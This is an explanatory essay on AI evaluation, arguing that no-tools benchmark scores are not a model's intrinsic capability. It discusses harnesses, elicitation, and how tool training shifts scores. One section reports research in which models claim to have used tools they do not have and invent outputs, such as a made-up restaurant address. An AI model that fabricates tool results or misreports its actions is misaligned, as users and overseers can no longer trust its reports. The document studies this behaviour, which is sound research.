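# Why a no-tools baseline is not the model's intrinsic capability

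## What does a no-tools score measure?

A language model is a trained network that takes text as input and computes how likely each fragment of text in its vocabulary is to come next. Companies and outside evaluators test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Besides writing text, many current models can use tools during a test to run code, search the web or work with files. Evaluators therefore often test a model twice, once with tools and once without. They tend to treat the no-tools score as the model's intrinsic capability, meaning what it can do by itself, and to attribute any further gain to the tools.

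"Model" means the network alone, which consists of weights, the numbers set by training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment in a very large body of text. In post-training, developers then use worked examples or reward good results to shape how it answers and uses tools.

A tool is an operation outside the model that the model can call during a task. In the process *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) describes, the model's input contains the question and descriptions of the available tools. The model still produces text one fragment at a time, but that text can include a structured call that names a tool and fills in its parameters. Software outside the model runs the call and returns the output, and the cycle can repeat until the model gives a final answer.

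The software around a model is called the harness (or, often, the "scaffold"). *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) counts everything around the model as part of the harness: the standing instructions, the tools, the way tool output is returned to the model, and the trimming of overlong conversations. The model and harness together make an agent. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a class of tasks.

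In an ablation, evaluators remove one component and measure how the result changes. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance, for instance by trying several prompts.

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator gives an agent 100 tasks, each of which is to find the errors in a company's spreadsheets. The agent solves 30 without tools, with the spreadsheets pasted in as text. It solves 60 with a shell (command-line access to a computer) and a skill on auditing spreadsheets. The evaluator writes that the model "has" 30% and that the shell and the skill supply the other 30 points. This conclusion can be wrong even if both counts are correct, because it treats a result under one set of conditions as a property of the model itself.

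Some papers treat a score without tools as a measure of the model's own capability. *AgentHop* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific papers and their citations, reruns every model with all tools removed "to separate parametric capability from tool-augmented capability", where "parametric" refers to what the weights hold. It then treats the gap between the two scores as the tools' contribution. *Beyond Gain* (2026) does something similar with skills. It runs a model three times without a skill, averages the results on the test items that concern what the skill teaches, and calls the average the "unaided capability score". It takes a high score as a sign that the model already knows the content. But the runs without the skill still take place in some harness, with some set of tools.

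### The score as a function of its conditions

A benchmark score depends on at least five things:

$$S = f(w, p, T, b, \gamma)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $p$ for the prompt (including any skill and any standing instructions), $T$ for the set of tools, $b$ for the token budget (how much text the model may produce before it must answer), and $\gamma$ for the grader. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter form, $B(M,H)$, for the joint result of a model and a harness. The longer form is more useful for ablations because it keeps the parts of the harness separate.

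A run without tools sets the toolset to the empty set, $T = \varnothing$, but the toolset is still an argument of the function. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) bases its experiment on this, keeping the question the same and using a variable that is 1 when a tool is available and 0 when it is not.

Removing the other conditions too would not isolate the weights, as Harding and Sharadin (2024) explain in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* The core of a language model maps a list of tokens (fragments of text coded as numbers) to a list of scores for the next token. Someone has to add a tokenizer, which converts text into tokens, and a procedure for picking one token after another from the scores, and has to decide how to word the question. Harding and Sharadin class all of this, along with any external system that executes the model's code, as "background conditions"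 of the evaluation. They admit that the boundary is largely a convention, and propose that a feature evaluators hold fixed in every test of a model may count as part of the model. A code interpreter (a tool that runs code the model writes) could then become "intrinsic" if nobody ever tested the model without one.

Changing any of the other arguments can change the score while the weights stay the same. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites a finding that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, score higher on difficult mathematics and science benchmarks when a larger token budget lets them write more steps. Extra computation can also matter when the model writes no extra text. The paper describes an experimental network that refines its internal state in repeated passes before it answers. It had to fill the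 gap in a sentence about someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars and needed larger jars because the "____ were too big". After a few passes the network favoured "jars", and after more passes it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer. The weights and the question stayed the same, and no tool was involved. The number of passes is a further condition, beyond the five in the formula.

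The prompt and the grader also affect the score. Millière and Rathkopf describe a comparison in which people beat language models at handling deeply nested sentences, after receiving instructions and practice that the models did not get. When a later researcher added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. Harding and Sharadin cite a coding test on which GPT-4 seemed to get worse between two updates because the grading rule did not account for a superficial change in how the model formatted its code.

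Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. Zhang and colleagues collect cases in which only the harness changes. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 solves 45.9% of the coding tasks in SWE-bench Pro under a standardised harness and 55.4% under Anthropic's Claude Code. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with nine harnesses on the public leaderboard of an older coding benchmark. The model solved 168 tasks with the worst harness and 317 with the best, a gap of almost 30 percentage points. The median gap between a model's best and worst harnesses is 15.6 points, compared with 5.4 points when developers resubmit the same model and harness. However, leaderboards are imprecise evidence. One resubmitted pairing solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks on different dates, probably because its harness had changed but kept the same name.

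Controlled experiments find smaller effects from the harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. *What Does a Harness Buy?* finds that, on a set of hard tasks, changing the harness alters the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same setup does, a median of 13% in both cases. Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness often matters more than the model. They had said that it would count against this thesis if a grid experiment on long tasks, with models of similar strength, found that the choice of model moved scores more than the choice of harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* appears to report such a result. But all three of its harnesses gave the model a shell, so the small effect of switching between them does not show that removing the tools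 would also have a small effect.

Published pairs of scores with and without tools often differ in several settings at once. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a third-party page on Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on it without tools and 64.7% with them. The run with tools had web search and code execution. It also condensed the conversation every 50,000 tokens, up to a total of three million, and added a marking step in which another model looked for answers copied from the web. Confirmed cases counted as wrong. The 7.9-point difference reflects all of these changes, so it does not measure the contribution of the tools alone.

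More runs do not cure this. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, a paper on what evaluations presuppose, write the observed score on a test item $i$ as

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the underlying capability, $s(x_i)$ the shift due to the phrasing of the item, $r(h)$ the shift due to settings such as the randomness of the output, $g(c)$ the shift due to context, and $\epsilon_i$ random error. Repetition averages out only $\epsilon_i$. The other terms are systematic, and they come back in every run under the same conditions. Jo and Wilson point out that, for phrasing, one can recover $\theta_i$ only by assuming that the shifts cancel out over all the natural ways of putting the question. Without such an assumption no data can divide the score between capability and shift. The toolset fits into the same equation. An evaluator who runs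 the spreadsheet test a thousand times without tools will know the 30% very precisely and will be no closer to knowing how much of it is due to the empty toolset.

### Three meanings of "intrinsic capability"

People who speak of a model's intrinsic capability may have any of three quantities in mind. In the notation above they are:

- performance under one fixed condition, $f(w, p_0, \varnothing, b_0, \gamma)$;
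- the best performance over a stated range $R$ of conditions, $\max_{(p,T,b) \in R} f(w, p, T, b, \gamma)$;
- what the same model would have scored had it never been trained with tools, $f(w', p_0, \varnothing, b_0, \gamma)$, where $w'$ stands for the weights that training without tools would have produced.

A no-tools score directly measures the model's performance under a fixed condition. This is the modest reading of the score, and it requires only that the evaluator describe the condition. It is useful to anyone who plans to use the model in that condition, such as in a product that offers no tools. In the example, "30% with the files pasted in as text, under this prompt and this budget" is a valid result.

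#### Best performance over a range

The philosophical literature on capability mostly concerns this quantity. It starts from the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, what a system does on a given occasion. Harding and Sharadin illustrate it with Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability. To avoid crediting machines with knowledge, Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success "under ideal conditions".

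Harding and Sharadin think that practitioners already work with a definition on which a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which it does so reliably. They consider this too generous, because a model told to output 57 whatever the question will give the correct answer to 23 + 34 without adding anything. So they also require the model to succeed reliably in those cases where its output is best explained as being directed at the task. They suggest a behavioural test in which the input is varied, and the answer should change when the numbers change but not when only the wording does.

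This clause removes some spurious successes but doesn't specify which tools the model may use. A model that sends every sum to a calculator also satisfies it, because its answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes. Whether the model "can add" then depends on whether the range $R$ includes calculators. The evaluator has to state the range and justify it by the purpose of the test, because no fact about the weights determines it.

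Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute that depends on such a choice. Language models do well at letter puzzles of the form "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?", but worse when the puzzle uses a shuffled alphabet. One group of researchers concluded that the models lack a general capacity for analogy. Another replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models do badly without a Python interpreter. If the test is meant to measure analogy, counting is a side demand, and the interpreter belongs inside $R$ because supplying it is like supplying pen and paper. It belongs outside $R$ in a test of counting, because it would do the counting for the model.

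A range can also exclude tools altogether, and "the best this model can do in text alone" is a sensible thing to ask. Even then a single no-tools run does not answer it, since the evaluator would have to search over prompts and budgets. What one run gives is a lower bound, apart from chance. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) uses it in this way. It puts questions meant for web-searching agents to models without search, counts a question as solved if one of four attempts succeeds, and finds scores between 20.4% and 62.0%, with an average of 38.9%. The inference runs in one direction: if a model answers correctly with all tools removed, retrieval cannot be the reason. (Even so, *LiveBrowseComp* does not regard a correct answer as proof of memorisation.)

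A wrong answer is much harder to interpret. In *AgentHop*, ten of nineteen models scored below 25% without tools on questions with four options. Blind guessing would average 25%, so unless those scores fell below chance by luck, something besides a lack of knowledge must be lowering them. *AgentHop* points to plausible wrong options that attract the models. Treating such a score as the model's parametric capability would rate the model below one that knows nothing and guesses at random.

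Researchers also disagree about whether maximum performance is the right summary of capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a model as having a capability only if its average performance over a distribution of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline, so success under one lucky prompt would not suffice. It separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need training. Harding and Sharadin prefer to compare models under each model's own best conditions, because identical conditions may handicap one model more than another. The maximum seems the better choice for a safety evaluator who asks what a model could do for a skilled user, and the average seems better for a buyer who wants to know what ordinary users will get. Under-elicitation means testing a model well below what it can reach in the use that matters, and a run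 without tools can be a case of it.

#### The model that never trained with tools

The third quantity concerns a different model. Harding and Sharadin hold that further training produces a new model, because they see no difference in kind between adjusting an existing network and training one from a given starting point. The model that would have existed without tool training therefore has its own set of weights, which usually nobody has trained. Removing the tools at test time changes $T$ but not the weights $w$, so the model keeps whatever habits it acquired in post-training while it had tools.

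Measuring this quantity requires training a twin, a second copy of the model that never has the tool. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) does this for models that can crop and enlarge parts of an image. It defines intrinsic capability as accuracy without the tool, which by itself is performance under a fixed condition. But it also repeats the same 200 steps of training without the tool and compares the two versions at 21 points. Their tool-free accuracies stayed close on both base models, so for that tool and that length of training, the ordinary no-tools score was a fair substitute for the twin's score. The ordinary score alone could not have shown this. The paper does not claim to isolate everything independent of the tool.

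In the spreadsheet example, the three quantities might easily be 30%, 55% and 37%. The 30% is the score from the run already made, the 55% is the model's best result with a shell and a generous budget but no skill, and the 37% is the score of an otherwise identical model post-trained without tools. These figures are consistent with each other, but the 30% is not enough to calculate the other two.

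### The Deep Research comment

A 2025 forum discussion shows how quickly people confuse the meanings of a no-tools score. In February, OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. It was built on a version of OpenAI's o3 model, further trained with reinforcement learning on research tasks. *Agents Go Deep*, a news item, reports its headline result of 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, which then had 3,000 questions. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's earlier o1 scored 9.4% and 9.1% without tools. In the LessWrong thread *openai releases deep research agent*, one participant objected that most of the difference might come from the tools.

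Another participant doubted that this mattered, arguing that a score for Deep Research without tools would be "either irrelevant or misleading" because much of the point of the training was to teach tool use. The commenter added that, "when deprived of the tools it is supposed to use", Deep Research might even do worse than the o3 model it came from.

The commenter wrote "might" and offered no measurement, so this is a conjecture. In the notation above, the conjecture is that $f(w_{\text{DR}}, p, \varnothing, b, \gamma) < f(w_{\text{o3}}, p, \varnothing, b, \gamma)$, meaning that the model with more training scores lower on the same test with the same empty toolset. If that can happen, a no-tools score may understate even what the model could do in text before its tool training. However, this comparison uses the parent model rather than the twin. The parent has had less training of every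 kind, so a gap in either direction would combine the effect of practising with tools and the effect of additional training in general.

A third participant suggested instead giving the rival models web search and a Python interpreter as well. That would be the fairer test of which system does better research, since $T$ would be the same for every system and would suit the task, but it would not test the conjecture. The loss is not inevitable either. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), two models that had learned tool use by one particular method scored within 0.3 points of their versions without that training on school mathematics problems without tools.

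## Why can a model trained with tools do worse without them?

A model trained to use tools can score lower without them than the model it came from, as the LessWrong commenter guessed. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a 20-point drop in a small open model. Other researchers have trained models with tools and found no loss, or even a gain. Distinguishing three reasons why a score can drop without tools helps explain why these results differ.

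One reason is that a model that was benefiting from a tool loses that help, however it was trained. Suppose a model has to count how many of 50,000 arrangements meet some condition. With a code interpreter, it can write a short loop to count them. Without one, it has to find a shortcut or go through the cases in text, where each step uses tokens and may go wrong.

Training may also have weakened the model's reasoning in text. Post-training adjusts the weights to make the worked examples, or the attempts that earned a reward, more likely. If those examples or attempts use the interpreter for every calculation, training does nothing to maintain the model's ability to do long calculations in text. It can also damage that ability, because the model uses the same weights whether it calculates in text or calls the interpreter. Machine-learning researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting.

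Finally, the model may go on behaving as if the tool were there. During training, the harness returned output after each finished block of code. In a no-tools test, the model may still write the block, but nothing runs it. The most likely text after a block of code is something that looks like output, so the model makes up results and reasons from them instead of working through the problem in text, which it might have been able to do.

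A little algebra shows what an evaluator would need in order to tell these apart. Write $f(w, T)$ for the score when only the weights and the toolset vary. Let $w_{\text{tool}}$ be the weights after training with tools and $w'$, as before, those of the twin. Then

$$f(w_{\text{tool}}, T) - f(w_{\text{tool}}, \varnothing) = \big[f(w_{\text{tool}}, T) - f(w', \varnothing)\big] + \big[f(w', \varnothing) - f(w_{\text{tool}}, \varnothing)\big]$$

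The left side is the drop the evaluator sees. The first bracket is how much better the tool-trained model does with its tools than the twin does. The second is how much training with tools lowered the model's performance in text, through forgetting and leftover habits together, and it is negative if that training improved the model's performance in text. Scoring one model with and without tools gives only the left side. Most researchers have no twin and use the model from before the tool training, which is an imperfect substitute.

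### Fine-tuning on solutions that use tools

Cheng and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an open model with 4 billion parameters. It writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, but it seldom used a Python interpreter when they gave it one. They had a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, solve mathematics problems with the interpreter, and then fine-tuned the small model on those solutions. They chose problems on which the larger model did much better with the interpreter than without it, so the small model practised on problems that favour code.

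On BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, the original model solved 54.3% without tools and the fine-tuned model solved 34.1%. The fine-tuned model reached the length limit of about 80,000 tokens in 44% of its answers, while the original never reached it.

With the interpreter, fine-tuning raised the score only from 50.3% to 53.5%. (The original model did slightly worse with the interpreter than without it, which is a separate problem.) An evaluator who tested only the fine-tuned model would subtract its no-tools score of 34.1% from 53.5% and credit the interpreter with 19.4 points. But the gap is wide because fine-tuning lowered the no-tools score, and even with the interpreter, the fine-tuned model scored a little below the original working in text.

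One of the failed answers shows how this can happen. The problem is to find the smallest positive whole number that is not a sum of 7,263 powers of two, each with a plus or minus sign, and give its remainder on division by 29. The model sensibly started with small cases and wrote a complete Python program to list the totals that four signed powers can make. It had no interpreter to run the program, so it wrote the list of results itself. The list left out 31, and the model took this as proof that four signed powers cannot make 31, although 16 + 8 + 8 − 1 = 31.

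The model repeated the procedure for five powers and then for several larger numbers, inventing the output each time, and settled on a false general formula. Later it wrote the same line of code more than 1,500 times, changing only the variable name, until it reached the limit of 81,920 tokens without giving a final answer. A larger token budget would not have helped, because the loop was making no progress.

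One transcript doesn't show how many of the cut-off answers failed in this way, but judging by the totals, failure to finish seems to explain much of the fall. If every cut-off answer counted as wrong, the fine-tuned model was right in about 61% of the runs it completed. The original completed all of its runs and was right in 54.3%. This comparison favors the fine-tuned model, because the runs it completed were probably on easier problems. Still, the fine-tuned model would have matched the original's score if just 46% of its cut-off runs had ended in a correct answer. So the leftover habit of writing code may explain a good part of the loss, though these figures cannot rule out forgetting.

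Models seem to pick up the habit of calling the interpreter early in training. Cheng and colleagues followed a 30-billion-parameter model through the same kind of fine-tuning and tested it with the interpreter available. At the start, its use of the interpreter rose sharply while accuracy fell and more answers hit the limit. The calls began to help only later.

To reduce this loss, the researchers mixed solutions written entirely in text into the training examples. The no-tools score on BeyondAIME rose to 49.0%, which recovered about three quarters of the loss but was still 5.3 points below the starting model's score. The share of cut-off answers fell to 19%. With the interpreter, the BeyondAIME score hardly changed (53.0%, against 53.5% before), and the score on another competition set, HMMT 2025, rose from 75.0% to 78.3%. This is some of the best evidence on the question because the starting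 model is the same and only the mix of examples differs.

### What reinforcement learning did next

After the fine-tuning, Cheng and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct final answers. They used 4,325 hard problems and gave the model each one in two forms, one that allowed the interpreter and one that required text only. They gave no extra reward for calling the interpreter. The table compares the original models with the final ones, after both stages of training, on tests without tools.

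| Accuracy without tools (%) | 4B, original | 4B, final | 30B, original | 30B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 82.5 | 79.2 | 88.8 | 89.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 75.6 | 81.7 |
| BeyondAIME | 54.3 | 58.5 | 65.9 | 71.0 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 57.0 | 61.0 | 66.1 | 72.3 |
| APEX 2025 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Only the smaller model's score on AIME 2025 fell. The set has 30 problems and the model tried each eight times, so the drop amounts to eight fewer correct answers out of 240. On BeyondAIME, the same starting model ended 4.2 points above its original score, whereas fine-tuning on tool-using solutions alone had lowered it by 20 points.

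The text-only versions of the problems may well explain the 4.2-point gain, but showing this would take a second run in which the model saw only the versions with tools. There is also no comparison model that spent the whole reinforcement stage on text. Such a model might have gained more than 4.2 points. In that case, the second bracket of the equation would still be positive, and training with tools would still have led to a lower score without tools than training on text alone.

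### Calls to tools that do not exist

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied the leftover habit more directly in *The Reasoning Trap*. They collected 296 tools and wrote a request for each that couldn't be fulfilled without it. In one version of the test, the model has no tools and the request names the missing one. A typical request asks the model to use a restaurant-address tool to find the Blue Elephant Restaurant. The model should say that it has no such tool, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have used it and gave the address "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". In the other version, the model has only one, irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

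This model responded wrongly in this way to 34.8% of the requests when it had no tools and 54.7% when it had an irrelevant one. After Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train it on artificial tasks that require tools, with reasoning before each call, the rates rose to 90.2% and 100%.

Training seems to have made the model worse at recognizing when it had no tools, rather than damaging it generally. The model improved from 13.6% to 23.5% on a benchmark of real tool calls over several turns, and slipped only from 62.4% to 59.8% on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

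Practice with tools may not fully explain why the model invents or misuses them. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the same starting model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no tools in the data, and the rates of invented or misused tools rose again in both versions of the test. They suggest that rewarding confident step-by-step reasoning teaches a model to fill gaps with plausible material, whatever the subject.

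They also compared the model's internal activity before and after the mathematics training, using a similarity measure on which 1 means identical. Similarity stayed above 0.9 throughout the network on mathematics questions, but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on requests for tools. So the training changed how the model processes requests it had never practised on, but this does not establish that the change caused the inventions.

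To test the role of reasoning, Yin and colleagues repeated the training on tool tasks with the reasoning passage left out. The rate without tools reached only 41.4%, compared with 90.2% when the passage was included. They take this as a sign that reasoning is the main driver. However, the model that reasoned also learned the training task much better, with a final reward of 0.45 against 0.28, so some of the difference may reflect how far training had moved each model from its starting point.

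These rates should be read with caution, partly because a request that names a tool encourages the model to pretend to have it. The judge, another language model, also counted any direct answer as an invention, even if the tested model didn't pretend to call a tool. Because the requests were impossible to fulfil, the test cannot show a loss of accuracy on problems that a model could solve in text.

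Both sets of experiments include Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the model Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned. Without tools, it gave a wrong response to 29.4% of the requests, compared with 3.4% for the version without the extra reasoning training. Yet before fine-tuning, it finished all its BeyondAIME answers in text. A model can therefore tend to invent tools when a request mentions one and still do sound mathematics without tools. An evaluator who removes the tools from a benchmark but leaves wording such as "look up" or "run" in the tasks may unintentionally trigger this tendency.

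Telling the model that it has no tools helps only a little. When Yin and colleagues added an explicit order not to use tools beyond those provided, the rate fell from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and dishonest responses brought it down to 55.8%, but the model's reward on the artificial tool tasks dropped from 0.45 to 0.34.

### Training that left work in text intact

CARL, the training method in *Knowing When to Ask*, produced the results within 0.3 points that the previous section mentioned. It uses reinforcement learning with a reward only for the final answer, but it divides the credit among the parts of each run. A second component, the critic, estimates at each boundary the chance that the model will end with a correct answer. If $V(s_k)$ is the estimate before a step and $V(s_{k+1})$ the estimate after it, the step earns

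$$A_k = V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k)$$

A search that raises the estimated chance of success from 0.3 to 0.7 receives a reward of 0.4. If the model could already answer and the estimate was 0.9 before the search, the reward is at most 0.1. The method therefore gives little reward for calls that the model doesn't need. Before the main training, the critic learns from runs of the original model, some with forced tool use and some without any tools.

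On GSM8K without tools, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 91.6% before this training and 91.4% after it, and the 3-billion-parameter model scored 85.3% and 85.6%. The training data included GSM8K problems, and before training the 7B model could solve 97% of the test questions without tools in at least one of five attempts, so it had plenty of chances to practise solving such problems without the tool. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test that was not in the training data, the larger model went from 74.2% to 74.3% and the smaller from 65.8% to 65.5%. Neither test requires the very long reasoning on which the model of Cheng and colleagues broke down, so a loss on harder problems could have gone unnoticed.

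In a further experiment, the researchers picked 200 search questions that the model could answer from memory, forced it to search anyway, and tampered with the results. With a working search, the 7B model answered 85.5% correctly. It scored 83.0% when the search returned nothing, 79.5% when it returned an unrelated passage, and 78.0% when it returned garbled text. The 3B model fell from 77.5% to 69.5% with garbled text. These losses are modest, but they came on questions that the model could answer without searching.

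Elsewhere, the 7B model searched on only 38.6% of the questions it could answer unaided, while a model trained with a standard method searched on 82.6%. That fits the idea that the division of credit discourages dependence on tools. But the second model was not given the no-tools tests or the sabotage test, so it might have done just as well on them.

There is also evidence that tools can help a model during training and then become unnecessary. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) trained an agent that can crop and enlarge parts of an image, using questions about where objects stand in three-dimensional space. At first, the agent enlarged part of an image in about 20% of its runs. During training, this share fell to about 2%, while accuracy on a benchmark of such questions rose to 59.2%. A second agent, trained and tested without the tool, reached 58.1%. Kim and colleagues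 compare the tool to scaffolding because early use seems to benefit the agent even after it stops using the tool.

The 1.1-point margin is weak evidence for this. Both agents started from weights that other researchers had already trained to use the tool, so even the second had prior training with it. The first agent could also still enlarge images during the test. It did so in only 2% of runs, but that would account for the whole margin if enlarging turned a wrong answer into a right one in slightly more than half of them.

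A second pair of runs shows a clearer difference. The researchers added a term to the training objective that rewards varied output, to make the agent explore more. Accuracy peaked at 62.9% with the tool available and at 57.8% without it, the latter slightly worse than without the added term. If the agent used the tool as rarely at the peak as at the end of training, when use stood at 3%, the 5.1-point gap is hard to explain by tool use in the test. The second bracket in the equation would then be negative, meaning that training with the tool made the agent better at working without it.

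### Withdrawing the tool during training

If constant access creates dependence, a trainer could remove the tool gradually. Two Stanford students tried this in a course project with a half-billion-parameter model. The task was Countdown, which involves combining three or four given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They first fine-tuned the model on a larger model's solutions so that it would call a calculator readily. They then trained that model with reinforcement learning in three separate ways: without the calculator, with the calculator always available, and with its availability falling steadily to zero over the first two thirds of training.

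The model that always had the calculator solved 54.3% of the problems with it and 3.6% without it. About two thirds of its attempts in the test without the calculator still contained a call to it. The model trained by reinforcement learning without the calculator solved 36.8% without it and made no such calls. The two models differ only in whether they had the calculator during reinforcement learning, so the second can serve as the twin. The first model's score drops by 50.7 points when the calculator is removed. Of these, 17.5 points are its lead over the twin when it has the calculator, and the other 33.2 result from training with the calculator always on.

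Withdrawing the calculator gradually removed that disadvantage. The third model also solved 36.8% without the calculator, and its reward kept rising after the calculator was permanently removed. But it did no better than the model that never had the calculator, and with the calculator it solved 48.8%, less than the model that always had it.

This is a small student study, with 50 test problems and one training run per version. The choice of test problems is unlikely to explain the gap between 36.8% and 3.6%, but another training run might give different figures. The initial fine-tuning also did harm. A model that skipped it and trained without the calculator solved 55.3%, so withdrawing the tool later fixed the dependence on it but could not restore what the model had lost in fine-tuning.

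### Which training choices seem to matter

The best-supported factor is whether the model still has to finish problems in text during training. Two experiments varied this directly, one by Cheng and colleagues using mixed examples and the other using gradual withdrawal with the students. In both, the loss shrank or disappeared. The studies that found no loss are also consistent with this explanation. By the end of training, Kim and colleagues' image agent was answering nearly everything without its tool, and CARL gave the model little reason to call a tool on questions it could already answer.

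The type of training alone does not determine the risk. The 20-point loss came from fine-tuning on worked examples, and performance recovered after reinforcement learning, but the students' model collapsed under reinforcement learning when the calculator was always on. That model had started with a strong habit of calling the calculator. The students had first tried a weaker set of examples, but the model then used the calculator too rarely for the experiment to be worth running. The risky combination seems to be a strong initial tool habit and training that does nothing to check it.

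Yin and colleagues trained a model on mathematics entirely in text, and this still made it more likely to invent a tool when a request called for one. Staying accurate on ordinary problems and recognising that a tool is missing appear to be separate abilities, and a no-tools mathematics score measures only the first.

All of these models are open, and those in the experiments on accuracy without tools have between 0.5 and 30 billion parameters. Yin and colleagues also measured how often much larger models invented tools when none were available. The rate was 10.8% for the ordinary version of DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and 17.6% for the reasoning version. For Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, the rates were 1.0% and 4.4%. The effect therefore persists at that size, though the rates are far below the small model's 90.2%. These pairs are weaker evidence than the controlled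 runs because they are finished products whose training differed in many ways. An outside evaluator of a closed frontier model would usually have neither the twin nor the version from before tool training, and so could not tell how much tool training had lowered or raised the model's no-tools score.

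## Can access to tools lower a model's score?

A model can score lower with tools than without them, even if it rarely uses them. Before any extra training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking did slightly worse on BeyondAIME when it had a Python interpreter, as the previous section noted. Cheng and colleagues ran the same test on two 30-billion-parameter models. One is a larger version of the same reasoning model, and the other is an "instruct" model, which its developers tuned to follow instructions rather than to reason at length.

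| Model | Accuracy without interpreter (%) | Accuracy with interpreter (%) | Solved at least once in four attempts, without / with (%) | Calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.3 | 50.3 | 66 / 62 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.0 | 58.0 | 79 / 68 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 51.3 | 39.5 | 66 / 58 | 1.38 |

Forgetting cannot explain these drops, because each model had the same weights in both tests. The 30B reasoning model lost 8 points while making so few calls that the average rounds to zero, so faulty code can't have caused its loss. The most likely cause is the prompt, which has to describe the interpreter and how to call it. In the notation of the first section, $p$ changed along with $T$. Cheng and colleagues did not test the new wording separately, so nobody knows which part of it lowered the scores. With 400 attempts in each condition, 8 points is 32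 answers, which is probably too many to be chance, though the small model's loss of 16 answers might be.

In tests by Cheng and colleagues, the instruct model's score fell by 11.8 points when it was offered tools, more than either reasoning model's. This doesn't fit their conclusion that reasoning models' scores, unlike those of standard instruct models, drop sharply with tools because their reasoning is easily disrupted. In problems solved at least once in four attempts, the 30B reasoning model did lose more than the instruct model (11 points against 8), but the 4B reasoning model lost only 4. The instruct model also called the interpreter more than once per attempt, so bad calls may have contributed to its loss.

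A tool call can do harm by hiding an error. In one example, the 30B reasoning model had to count arrangements that are distinct under symmetry. It first reasoned in text and got 2420/32 = 75.625, which cannot be a count. It should have looked for the mistake at that point, but instead it wrote a short program that repeated its wrong assumptions and rounded the result down to a whole number. The program returned 75, which the model gave as its answer, but the correct answer is 88.

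Training can reverse the effect of the interpreter. After both stages of training described in the previous section, the 30B model scored 71.0% on BeyondAIME without the interpreter and 82.5% with it, and the 4B model scored 58.5% without it and 71.3% with it. The interpreter lowered the 30B model's score on this test by 8.0 points before training and raised it by 11.5 points after. The measured effect of an interpreter is therefore specific to the pairing of model and tool.

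### Gains and losses on different questions

A modest change in the average can conceal much larger changes underneath. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDiana*, compared results question by question. They paired three open models (Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-4-31B-IT and Kimi-K2.6) with three open-source harnesses called OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and OpenCode. As a reference, each model also answered directly, in a single response without tools. The five main benchmarks have short answers that a program can check, in mathematics, science and questions about images. (Two further benchmarks require editing files or running commands, so there is no direct answer to compare with.)

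The effect of a harness depended on the model and the task. On all five benchmarks, Qwen scored lower in each of the three harnesses than without one, while Gemma scored higher in ZeroClaw. Kimi scored higher in OpenClaw than without a harness on a set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but lower on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

The most detailed results are for Qwen on GPQA-Diamond. "Gained" questions are those Qwen got right in the harness but not directly, and "lost" questions are the reverse.

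| Qwen on GPQA-Diamond | Correct, of 198 | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 159 | – | – |
| ZeroClaw | 154 | 13 | 18 |
| OpenCode | 145 | 10 | 24 |
| OpenClaw | 131 | 8 | 36 |

In ZeroClaw, the number of correct answers fell by only 5, but the outcome changed on 31 questions. Between them, the four setups solved 175 of the 198 questions, 16 more than direct answering alone. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the harnesses add nothing for Qwen on this test.

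Some of these changes would have happened without any harness, because Qwen had one attempt per question in each setup and a model that takes the same test twice doesn't get exactly the same questions right. The 31 changes in ZeroClaw are 16% of the questions, close to the 13% that *What Does a Harness Buy?* found for reruns on its hard tasks. Their split of 13 against 18 could easily be luck, unlike the split of 8 against 36 in OpenClaw. The total of 175 counts questions solved in at least one of four attempts, while the 159 comes from a single direct attempt. Four direct attempts would also have solved more than 159 questions between them, but Zhou and colleagues do not report how many.

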